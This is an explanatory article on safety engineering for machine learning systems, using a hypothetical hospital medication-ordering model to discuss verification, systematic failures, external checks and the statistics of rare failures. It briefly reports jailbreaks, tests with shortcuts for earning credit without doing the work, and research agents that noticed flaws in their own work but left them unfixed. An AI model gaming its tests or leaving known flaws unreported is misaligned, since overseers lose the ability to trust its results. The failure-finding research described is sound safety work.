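# Systematic Failures and External Checks in the Safety Engineering of Machine Learning Systems

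## What it means to check a machine learning system

A machine learning system is a computer system in which at least one component gets its behaviour from data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Such components read medical scans, steer cars, write software and draft prescriptions. Checking such a system means gathering evidence that its behaviour is acceptable for some use. Engineers have done this for aircraft, reactors and medical devices for decades, and most of their vocabulary also applies to machine learning. But the written description of what a component should do, against which they judge everything else, carries over poorly.

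The following discussion uses the example of a hypothetical language model in a hospital that reads a patient's chart and drafts a medication order, giving the drug, dose, route and frequency. The generator is the learned component that proposes an output. In this example, the generator is the language model and its output is the draft order.

### Behaviour that comes from data

To write an ordinary dosing program, a pharmacist specifies a child's dose in milligrams per kilogram up to a ceiling, and a programmer turns that rule into code. Anyone who doubts the result can look up the line. A learned component has no line of code that states its rule. It is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which training changes little by little until the function's outputs fit the examples. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025)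 describes the main ways of doing this. In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the component tries actions and receives rewards. In self-supervised learning, it predicts a missing piece of the data from the rest, such as the next word of a sentence. Language models begin with next-word prediction and usually get further training of the other kinds.

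The training examples are the specification of a machine learning component, as the National Academies put it. Nobody can collect an example for every possible combination of inputs, so this specification "will always be incomplete". The component's behavior between examples depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two known cases should get a response between their two answers. This assumption is reasonable when the input is a child's weight, but it can go badly wrong when the input is kidney function, because some drugs that suit a patient on one side of a threshold are dangerous on the other.

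Training examples can also fit more than one rule. The National Academies mention an image classifier for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. The photographs fit both a rule based on the animals' appearance and a rule based on snow, and training produced a mixture of the two that nobody had chosen.

Written specifications also have gaps, but a reviewer can read a written rule and notice that it doesn't cover pregnant patients. A million charts contain no comparable passage to check, and a model trained on them may handle the missing case perfectly well or not at all.

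### Harm, hazard, requirement, specification

The National Academies define harm as injury to people or damage to health, property, or the environment. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates for that use, so a safe system can still carry some risk, and the threshold may differ between a hospital and a research ward.

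Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for a widely used method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. In the hospital, one hazard is that the system holds an active order for a drug to which the patient is allergic. Harm follows only if a nurse gives the drug and the patient reacts. "The model misread the chart" is a cause of the hazard. The handbook warns against confusing causes with hazards, since an analyst who writes down only that cause will overlook others, such as a missing allergy record or two patients with the same name. The hazard can be restated as a safety constraint that the system must not hold such an order.

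The difference between a requirement and a specification matters more than it sounds. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, uses the words loosely in its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002): a requirement is any need or expectation, and a specification is a document that states requirements. *Gathering Requirements*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning products, draws a sharper line. A requirement is about the world: the patient must not receive a drug that will cause an allergic reaction. A specification is about inputs and outputs: no drug in the draft may match an entry in the chart's allergy field. Assumptions connect them, in this case the assumption that the allergy field is complete. The chapter writes the connection as

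ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ and IMPL ⊨ SPEC

which means that the assumptions and the specification together must guarantee the requirement, and that the implementation must satisfy the specification.

The textbook's example is Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993. The thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, must never engage in the air. The software could not directly detect whether the plane was in the air, so the specification blocked the reversers unless each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. On a wet runway in strong wind, the wheels aquaplaned and one landing gear stayed unloaded. Neither condition held for several seconds, and the pilot could not brake in time. The software met its specification, but the specification was based on the false assumption that a plane meeting neither condition must still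 be in the air.

Both halves of the formula are harder to apply to a learned component. The component's specification is a set of examples, so "the implementation satisfies the specification" has no precise meaning, and the assumptions now include that the examples resemble the patients the system will encounter in use.

Nothing stops the hospital from writing a specification for the drafts, though, even if it cannot write one for the model. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025), a benchmark study of prescription review, sorts prescribing errors into categories that convert easily into rules:

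- the dose, frequency and duration follow the guidelines;
- the drug suits the patient's age, pregnancy status, liver and kidneys;
- the drug treats the condition in the diagnosis;
- the patient has no documented allergy to the drug or to a close chemical relative.

*One Score, Two Speeds* (2025), on software for entering clinical orders, includes similar items in its list of safety checks, such as that no medication conflicts with a "supplied" allergy. Both lists are specifications, and they check only for allergies that someone has recorded, so an order can meet them and still include a drug the patient is allergic to.

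### Verification, validation, testing, formal verification, monitoring

Verification establishes that a system meets its specification, which for the hospital means evidence that the drafts obey the four rules. Validation establishes that the system serves its purpose, which includes asking whether those were the right rules. The National Academies summarize the usual distinction as building the system correctly versus building the correct system. Suppose the hospital copied its dose ceilings from a handbook for adults and then opened a children's ward. Every draft could stay under the ceilings and pass verification while children received adult doses, a mistake that only validation is meant to find.

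Testing can check whether a model follows its rules or whether it helps the people who use it. A hospital might run the model on 5,000 old charts and count the drafts that break a rule, or let pharmacists try it on a ward and see whether it helps. According to the FDA guidance, a developer "cannot test forever", and testing alone usually does not establish that software is fit for its use. The FDA wrote this about conventional programs, whose code is easier to review than a trained model.

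Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set, instead of testing a sample of inputs. For a twenty-line program that compares a dose with a ceiling, an engineer can prove that the program never approves a dose above the ceiling, whatever the chart contains. The language model is a poor candidate for this kind of proof. According to the National Academies, existing proof methods for neural networks cover narrow classes of input changes and do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

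Monitoring begins when the system goes into use. Staff might track how often pharmacists alter the drafts, and look for a jump after a new drug arrives or the patient population changes. The National Academies describe medical imaging systems that were trained on a university hospital's patients and had higher error rates at hospitals serving other groups, such as veterans or rural communities. Updates are another reason to keep monitoring. Of 242 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 that the FDA traced to software, 192 came from defects introduced by a later change, so a new version of the model needs its own verification. Monitoring catches problems late, because some patients have already had the wrong order by the time the change shows up in the data.

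### The generator, the output and the surrounding system

These activities can have quite different objects, and much confusion about "tested" AI comes from leaving the object unstated.

One can check the generator by scoring it on a set of questions. *Human-Level and Beyond* used a 100-item examination (51 single-choice, 10 multiple-choice and 39 short-answer questions) to compare language models directly with clinical pharmacists. Vendors also run such comparisons. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reported research by the clinical AI company Doximity in which general-use models made many dosing errors and Doximity's own dose verification tool did better. A company's comparison of its product with its rivals' deserves less weight than an independent one, but it is the same kind of evidence. Such a score gives some idea of how often the model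 errs on similar questions, but it does not show whether a particular draft for a particular patient is one of the errors.

Checking each output answers that narrower question. Computer scientists have studied the idea since the 1980s under the name of program checking, which *A (de)constructive approach to program checking* (2008) describes as considering correctness input by input instead of verifying the full program. Multiplying back to check a long division is an example. Mori and Itoh restate the definition by Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan, who introduced the notion. With high probability, the checker must answer "correct" on any input if the program is correct on all inputs, and "incorrect" on any input the program gets wrong. The checker may give either answer when a faulty program is right on the given input, so a program that is wrong on many other inputs can still pass.

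Unlike a division problem, a medication order often has no single right answer to compare a draft with, but the hospital can still test each draft against its four rules. Such a test is a verification-like check. It shows whether one output follows the rules but proves nothing about the generator.

The surrounding system is everything else between the model and the patient, including the chart, the pharmacist and the nurse. A Utah programme that lets a chatbot called Doctronic renew prescriptions, launched in January 2026, shows why this system needs separate attention. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history, looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database, and transfers the patient to a doctor if anything needs more attention. In the first phase, doctors review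 every refill order. In July the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills, but eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had already asked for a halt, citing side effects and drug interactions. Dropping the doctors' review would change the system a great deal without changing the model, so a test score for the model cannot show whether that step is acceptable.

A passing result shows only that one output satisfied the rules on the check's list. To call the model safe, one would also have to account for all its future outputs and the rules that nobody thought to list. A long run of passes supports that claim less than one might hope. If the check has no rule about drug interactions, ten thousand passes are no evidence that the model handles them safely.

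### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A check becomes a gate when every output must pass through it before taking effect. If the gate rejects a draft, a fallback takes over. In the hospital, this could be a doctor writing the order by hand. The gate can err by accepting a draft that breaks a requirement (false acceptance) or by rejecting one that meets every requirement (false rejection).

Checks on prescriptions both miss errors and raise false alarms. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested reviewers on 91 error scenarios drawn from 40 clinical cases. The best arrangement, a pharmacist working with a language model, reached a recall of 0.61 and a precision of 0.57. Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewers caught, and precision is the share of their alarms that pointed to a real error. Suppose a gate with the same recall and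 precision checks 1,000 drafts, of which 100 break a requirement. It catches 61 of those and lets 39 through. It also blocks about 46 good drafts, because only 57 percent of its roughly 107 alarms are correct.

| | Gate accepts the draft | Gate rejects the draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft meets the requirements** | Correct acceptance: the patient gets a suitable order (854) | False rejection: a suitable order waits for a doctor (46) |
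| **Draft breaks a requirement** | False acceptance: an unsuitable order goes to the ward (39) | Correct rejection: the fallback takes over (61) |

The numbers are only an illustration. The study's cases were built around errors, and on a ward where errors are rarer, a larger share of the same reviewers' alarms would probably be false. A false acceptance can injure someone directly, while a false rejection mostly wastes time. But a false rejection that delays an antibiotic can also injure someone, and staff who see too many pointless alarms tend to start dismissing them.

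A check is sound if it never accepts an output that breaks the property it tests. A check that rejects everything is sound, so the hard part is building a sound check that still accepts most good outputs. Soundness also guarantees only the property tested, as the Warsaw runway accident showed. A program that compares a drug order with the allergy field in a patient's record can be sound for "no conflict with a recorded allergy" and still pass a penicillin order for a patient whose penicillin allergy nobody recorded.

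### The argument for checks outside the model

The case for external checks is a chain of four claims, and each link is open to dispute.

Checking a machine learning system starts from the claim that the failures of learned components are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause in the data, the design or the specification and recur whenever the triggering conditions recur. Copying makes this worse. According to the FDA guidance, manufacturers can easily produce thousands of copies of a program that function exactly like the original, but this helps only if the original is correct. A model that mishandles one combination of drug and kidney disease will do so in every hospital that installs the model.

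If a machine learning system fails whenever a particular combination of conditions occurs, a tester who finds that combination can reproduce the fault and have it repaired. But a test set that lacks the combination gives no warning of the fault, and there are too many possible combinations to rely on testing alone. The National Academies add that current learned components rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events.

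Engineers therefore look for safety in the whole system. *Safety*, another chapter of the Carnegie Mellon textbook, advises treating every model as an unreliable component and asking how to build a safe system from such parts. According to the chapter, this advice will still apply as models improve, because mistakes "will still happen eventually", so the system needs something to stop them from doing harm.

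The final step puts checks outside the model, where a fault in the model cannot disable them. Medicine has long worked this way, with pharmacists reviewing what doctors prescribe. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* notes that China's hospital rules name pharmacists as the primary reviewers of prescriptions, but warns that growing volumes leave them less time for each one. An external check also has its own specification and blind spots. If a hospital has a second language model review the first one's drafts, and both learned from much the same text, the second may share the first's blind spots and miss its errors.

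## Systematic failures and why averages miss them

The case for external checks rests on the claim that learned components fail systematically. Safety engineers used that term long before machine learning. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can remove it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), a technical report on using AI in such systems, adopts the definition word for word.

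Random failures come from physical causes. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli explain that hardware wears out, breaks or is disturbed by something such as an electromagnetic field, and that software does not. A hospital can fix an infusion pump with a burned-out motor by replacing the motor, but a dosing program that mishandles kidney disease will make the same errors on a new computer.

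Software failures can still look random. A program is right or wrong on each input, but the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the errors do too. A ward might see two wrong doses eleven days apart, and both could come from the same fault, triggered by the same rare combination of drug and disease. Butler and Finelli therefore use a failure probability p per input. The chance of at least one failure in n inputs is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

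According to ISO/IEC, functional safety was mainly concerned with random hardware failures until software took over safety functions, when attention moved to mistakes in design and development. Engineers know a good deal about avoiding such mistakes in ordinary software, but they gained that knowledge from components specified in advance rather than learned from data.

### A model that is wrong three times in ten

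The definition is harder to apply to language models. They usually choose each next word by a weighted draw, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose the hospital's model fails to reduce the dose in 30% of its drafts for patients with severe kidney disease. A second draft for the same patient may well have the right dose, which raises the question of whether the failure is random.

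Each output is sampled at random, but the 30% probability depends only on the model and the query, so it is the same on every server that runs the model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this number the elicitation probability of a query, meaning the chance that an output sampled for that query shows a given behaviour. The fixed relation that IEC 61508 requires therefore exists, but it connects the cause to a probability instead of to each output, which stretches the standard's wording. The second half of the definition fits as written, since new hardware leaves the 30% unchanged and only a change to the design will move it.

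Asking again can help if the hospital requests three drafts and takes the majority, which cuts the error rate to about 22% even if all the wrong drafts agree. But adding a vote changes the design, and it helps only because the model is right more often than not. If the model erred on 70% of drafts, the same vote would raise the error rate to 78%.

Some failures are spread across many queries. Jones and colleagues found many queries with elicitation probabilities below 1%, and they found that the total risk over a large number of queries can be high even when no single query is dangerous. The cause still lies in the model, but there may be no single kind of prompt that triggers the failure.

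### What an average leaves out, and what an attacker changes

An average error rate doesn't show which inputs a model gets wrong. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models that each get 99% of orders right. The first is wrong on 1% of orders for every kind of patient. The second is wrong on every order for dialysis patients, who account for 1% of orders, and right on all the others. The two models have the same average error rate, even though the choice between them matters a great deal to dialysis patients.

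Real models do show something like the second pattern. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports groups of questions where errors are concentrated, for various combinations of language model and dataset. Scores can also hide differences in how often models fail. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which samples the same prompts repeatedly, warns that models with comparable scores by category can differ by an order of magnitude in how often they should be expected to fail in use. The ratios also depend on whether one counts only harmful answers as failures or includes missing refusals and gibberish.

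Failures that an attacker provokes need separate treatment, and the National Academies list them separately. Researchers have fooled vision systems with stickers on real objects, and on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to such attacks, accuracy under attack has not risen much above 70%. The weakness is often systematic, since the same sticker keeps working, but the attacker chooses the inputs. An attacker who knows about a fault can trigger it every time, even if an honest user might hit it only once in a million tries, so a failure rate measured in ordinary use is of little help against attackers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead groups jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, with other shifts in the inputs away from the training data.

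### Where the faults come from

Gaps in the training data are the most obvious source of systematic failures, but a model can also do poorly on rare cases that the data includes. Training reduces the total error, and it can do this by increasing mistakes on rare cases if that reduces mistakes on common ones. Say a model errs on 0.5% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. If rare cases make up 1% of a hospital's patients, the overall error rate is about 0.7%, which raises no concern. If the hospital opens a specialist clinic and the share rises to 10%, the error rate climbs to about 2.5%, though the model hasn't changed.

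This is one form of distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. The National Academies describe two others. The training data may cover some of the intended conditions poorly. For example, a system trained on clear photographs of stop signs would have trouble with stop signs in harsh weather. The training data may also come from a simulator, which developers use when real examples of a dangerous situation are hard to collect, and the simulator may differ from the world in some way that matters.

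The snow that the bear classifier relied on is a spurious cue. Something similar could happen in the hospital if only the kidney ward used a certain chart template. A model could learn to reduce doses whenever the template appears, and it would do well on every test until the ward changed its software.

To train an object detector, people draw a box around each object and name what is in it. Labelling errors, such as missing boxes or wrong names, harm the detector. Occasional slips probably do limited damage, but an ambiguous instruction that leads all the annotators to make the same mistake is worse, because the model learns the mistake as a rule.

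More data from use does not reliably fix these problems. ISO/IEC warns that reinforcing a model with newly observed cases gives extra weight to the frequent ones and can steer the model away from rare behaviour that does occur.

The last source is a component that many products share. If it has a fault, every product built on it may have the same fault, even when the products come from unrelated companies.

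### MultiMon and the faults of a shared component

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, showed how widely such a fault can spread. Many image generators of the time passed the user's text through CLIP, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. If CLIP gives nearly the same embedding to two sentences with different meanings, a generator that relies on it cannot distinguish them, and at least one of the two pictures is likely to be wrong.

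Their system, MultiMon, uses this to find failures without drawing a single picture. It works in three steps:

1. **Scraping.** MultiMon compares every pair of sentences in a large collection. It keeps the 150 pairs whose CLIP embeddings are most alike, provided that a second text model rates the two sentences as different in meaning.
2. **Categorising.** A language model such as GPT-4 reads these pairs and describes the general kinds of mistake behind them, for example ignoring negation, or treating "a few" and "many" as the same.
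3. **Generating.** GPT-4 writes 82 new pairs for each description, and MultiMon counts how many of them CLIP also confuses.

GPT-4 identified 14 systematic failures of the CLIP text encoder. For 12 of them, CLIP confused at least half of the new pairs. To check whether GPT-4 was repeating descriptions of these weaknesses from its training data, Tong and colleagues asked language models for failures without showing them the scraped pairs. This produced only 2 of the 14.

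Two authors then labelled the generated images without knowing which method had produced the text. The generators erred on 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs, against 20.5% for a baseline that started from random pairs of captions. The paper's introduction gives these figures for five generators (DALL-E, Midjourney 5.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion), but its fuller account of the labelling omits DALL-E. A pair counted as a failure if either picture was wrong, which is a fairly generous rule, and the baseline's 20.5% suggests that these generators were not very dependable to begin with.

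The generators are long out of date, but the point about shared parts is not. Repairing CLIP would not have repaired the products, because most of them would have needed retraining on the new embeddings. (Many of the same prompts also defeated two generators with other text encoders, so sharing a component is not the only way for different models to fail on the same input.)

### What automated search finds in newer models

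MultiMon needed a collection of sentences to search, whereas *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write new test questions whose answers it can check by running code or searching the web. A search procedure divides the budget between unexplored topics and small variations on questions that the tested model got wrong. Across 12 models and five starting benchmarks, the error rate on the generated questions ranged from 31% for GPT-oss-20b to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B. Each question cost less than ten cents.

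Those percentages mostly measure how good the search is, because a search that targets weak spots will produce a high error rate from almost any model. The grouping of the failures is more informative. DeepSeek-V3.2's failures on the existing benchmarks formed 4 clusters, while the search found 10. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the numbers were 2 and 11. But for the five models with published figures, about a third to a half of the failures belonged to no cluster, so many errors did not appear to be part of a pattern.

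*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the patterns hold up when tested again in agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps, such as editing files or working in a terminal. The study ran 22 combinations of model and supporting software, including recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and collected 1,244 failures, which were condensed into 536 descriptions. One describes an agent that keeps planning the action it needs to take but never takes it.

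For some failures they went a step further. A language model proposed a cause, and the system then built new tasks that kept the suspected trigger and changed the rest. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet and stopped without saving the report, the new task might be a database query that also ends with saving a file. Of 119 explanations that reached this stage:

| What happened on the new tasks | Explanations |
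|---|---|
| The error recurred in at least two thirds of them | 20 |
| The error recurred in fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| The error never recurred | 48 |
| Fewer than three new tasks, so no verdict | 25 |

Only about a fifth of the explanations with a verdict passed. The other failures were not necessarily random in the IEC sense. The true trigger may have been narrower than the explanation claimed, or the agent may have a 30% fault of the kind described above and have happened not to fail the second time. Still, a convincing explanation of why a model failed is evidently weak evidence that it will fail that way again.

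The tests were often broken too. In 1,451 rounds of building them, an automatic trial run rejected 349 candidates, and a reviewing model rejected another 638 that had passed the trial. The most common defect was a shortcut for earning credit without doing the work. Anyone who skips this review will report some failures that were caused by faulty tests.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) checked 800 runs of research agents against a list of 45 failure patterns and found 12,712 matches, or about 16 per run. The most common pattern, "uncorrected self-awareness", appeared in 82.5% of the runs. Judging by the name, this means that an agent noticed a flaw in its own work but didn't fix it. Such counts depend on a judge that can read a long record correctly, and *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) gives reason for caution. It asked six frontier models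 to find the step where a failed run first went wrong. On software engineering tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B identified the exact step in 17.9% and 19.1% of cases, respectively. Noticing that a run had failed was easier, but every model tended toward either false alarms or missed failures.

### The arithmetic of a rare failure

Searching for failures is one way to test a model. The other is to draw inputs at random and count. Suppose the hospital's model is always wrong about one input in 10,000, say a particular drug combined with a particular kidney condition. Each random test misses that combination with probability 0.9999. The chance that 10,000 tests all miss it is

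0.9999^10,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

If a model always fails on a type of case that makes up one in 10,000 inputs, it has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 10,000 randomly drawn tests, even though the failure could be lethal. If it fails on only 30% of those cases, the chance rises to 74%.

The same calculation can give an upper bound on the failure rate p after n tests with zero failures. The usual bound is the rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

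| Random tests, all passed | Chance that the faulty model passes them all | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures per day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |

At a million uses a day, the faulty model produces about 100 wrong orders daily, all involving the same drug and the same condition. Unrelated errors would be spread over many kinds of patients, but all the harm from these falls on one small group, every day, until somebody notices that the errors are connected.

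The bound of 3/n also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a system's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. If the fatal combination is a hundred times as common in a kidney clinic as in the general hospital, the model fails on one order in a hundred at the clinic, regardless of its results in the hospital's tests.

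Even a clean test record can be hard to interpret. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages. Testers start the agent at the beginning of each stage and see whether it gets through. Suppose the task has four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure in the real world sends the agent back to the start, one could allow it 169 attempts and still be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task is at most 1 in 100. If the agent keeps the progress it has made, one could allow it only 10. Both figures also assume that the agent is no more capable in the real world than from the testers' prepared starting points, which the test cannot show.

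### Why identical copies give no protection

Engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts by duplicating the parts. If each of two power supplies fails on one day in 1,000, and they fail independently, both fail on one day in a million. Littlewood and Strigini point out that such schemes do not address design faults. Two copies of the same dosing program, given the same chart, make the same mistake, so comparing their outputs does not reveal it.

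A second copy of a language model can help, because its sampled output may differ from the first's, but the average error rate greatly overstates how much. Suppose 1% of prompts are troublesome, and the model errs on 30% of drafts for those and never on the rest. Its average error rate is 0.3%. If the two copies were treated as independent, multiplying 0.3% by itself would predict that both are wrong on 9 prompts in a million. In fact both are wrong on 9% of the troublesome prompts, which is 900 in a million. The prediction is a hundred times too low because it uses an average over the prompts where the model is weak and all those where it isn't. If the model always errs on the troublesome 1%, both copies are wrong on 10,000 prompts in a million, and the second provides no benefit.

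Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a similar example for a task with two steps. Suppose each step, tested alone, succeeds 1% of the time. If the steps are independent, an agent with one try at each completes the task once in 10,000 runs. If a single hidden condition determines the outcome of both steps, it completes the task once in 100 runs. Testing the two steps separately gives the same results in both cases.

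### How low a failure rate testing can prove

Littlewood and Strigini cite an aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate reliability in this range. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1,141,550 years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure is far too few for a confident estimate.

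Computers can test a system faster than real time, but the time needed to check the answers limits how much this helps. Butler and Finelli considered faster testing, which helps somewhat with slow systems. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so its failure rate per input has to be tiny. A system that gets one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 1.32 years of testing. Drafting medication orders lies somewhere in between, and a developer today can run thousands of copies of a model at once. But someone still has to decide whether each draft is right. To show a failure rate below one in a million, the hospital needs three million tests without a failure. At one minute of a pharmacist's time per draft, checking them would take 50,000 hours, or roughly 25 years of full-time work.

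Finding and fixing faults also gets slower over time. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a command and control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. The total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults get fixed early, and the faults that remain rarely show up. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Fixes can also introduce new faults, as the FDA's device recalls showed.

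Newer methods try to estimate how often rare failures happen without waiting for them. Jones and colleagues measure how likely each query in a small test is to elicit the failure, then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities. They rescale each probability p to a score ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls roughly along a straight line, and extending the line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. Another approach splits a rare event into more likely stages. A one-in-a-million event might have six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the one before, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate a one-in-ten chance. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for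 Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that repeatedly shifts the sampling budget to unfinished answers that seem to be heading toward the failure.

These methods yield a lot of information from limited testing. But each requires someone to name the failure in advance. They can estimate how often a model will explain how to make chlorine gas, but they can't help with a fault that nobody has thought of. Jones and colleagues also assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries.

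### What a discovered pattern establishes

If a failure pattern recurs on new inputs, the fault is real, and engineers can use the pattern to test a repair. The recurrence does not show how often the fault will matter. MultiMon and its successors deliberately choose inputs that are likely to cause failures, so their hit rates do not estimate how often a system will fail on a hospital ward.

It is also impossible to tell from a list of failure patterns whether the list is complete, because a search finds failures only where it looks. MultiMon searched two collections of sentences and found confusions about time in only one, and confusions about numbers in only the other. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a questioner to look for failures in models that answer questions about images. The questioner found 126 failures,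 modestly more than the 109 found by the best competing method, but it also explored 11 skills that none of the other methods had explored. Someone who used only those methods would have had no sign that these skills were missing.

Statistics can at least help estimate how much remains unseen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) builds on Good–Turing estimation, which in its simplest form divides the number of kinds of case that appeared exactly once in a sample by the sample size. If 10,000 charts contain 200 combinations of drug and disease that occur only once, then about 2% of future charts will have a combination missing from the sample. At a million charts a day, that is 20,000 charts, and the estimate does not identify the new combinations or show whether the model gets them right.

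## Whether safety belongs to the model or to the whole system

Suppose the hospital somehow obtained a complete list of its model's faults. The list still would not show whether patients were safe, because that also depends on what the pharmacists, the nurses and the rest of the software do with each draft. Many safety engineers draw a stronger conclusion, that safety is not a property of a component at all. Their argument has three premises:

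1. A component causes harm only through its surroundings.
2. The same component can be safe in one setting and unsafe in another.
3. Components that each meet their specification can still combine into an accident.

If so, nobody can establish safety by examining a component alone, and no test score for a machine learning model, however good, could show that a product built on it is safe.

### Parts that work and systems that fail

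Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, is the best-known defender of this view. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she distinguishes reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that something meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. A driver who brakes too late can hit the car in front even though the brakes worked as designed. Likewise, a draft order for ten times the right dose hurts nobody until a pharmacist approves it and a nurse gives the drug.

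The setting can change which behaviour counts as dangerous. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers have to limit the force it can apply. A grip that is fine in a factory could break a resident's wrist. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

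Engineers can try to analyse a component for every setting at once. The car industry calls such a component a "safety element out of context", but McDermid and colleagues say that this approach is difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that a manufacturer might fit to each wheel, to the rear wheels only, or to the rear axle and both front wheels. Covering all these arrangements was harder than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

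The least obvious of the three premises is that an accident can happen even when each part works correctly. Leveson supports it in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* with several losses, including that of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA launched in January 1999. The lander was supposed to shut down its descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, because a longer burn could tip it over. Magnetic sensors in its three legs detected contact, but they also tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up according to lecture notes by Easterbrook (2001). Engineers knew about the false signal, but the software requirements did not describe it, so the software's designers did not allow for it. Most likely, the software took the signal for a touchdown and shut down the engines when it began to use the sensor data, at 40 metres. The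 lander would then have fallen and hit the surface at 22 metres per second.

This account is a reconstruction, because the lander was not designed to send data during its descent. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the review board found compelling evidence for the early shutdown but could not rule out other causes, such as a failed heat shield.

The example also doesn't quite fit the argument. The sensors behaved normally for their type, and the software followed its detailed requirements. But Leveson mentions another, more general requirement, that the software protect against a premature touchdown signal, so the software arguably did violate its specification. It is probably fairest to say that nobody turned this general requirement into one specific enough to test. Checking the sensors and the software separately against their detailed requirements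 would not have exposed the problem.

Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". That seems right, but reliability can still matter a great deal. Seat belts are also neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving a crash, yet they save many lives.

### Drawing the boundary around a learned component

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's ideas to AI. One of its examples is a model that predicts where crimes will occur. Developers can adjust the model until its outputs pass a statistical test of fairness. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they may still make more arrests there, and those arrests become training data for the next version. Examining the model alone would not reveal this loop, because part of the loop is what the police do.

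Dobbe therefore wants the analysis to cover every condition that designers can influence, including how people use the outputs. Whoever or whatever controls a process needs four things: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it works. The hospital's language model does badly on observation, because it reads the chart and writes a draft but gets no information about whether the patient got better. If the hospital wants to catch a certain kind of order that keeps harming people, it has to give that job to somebody else.

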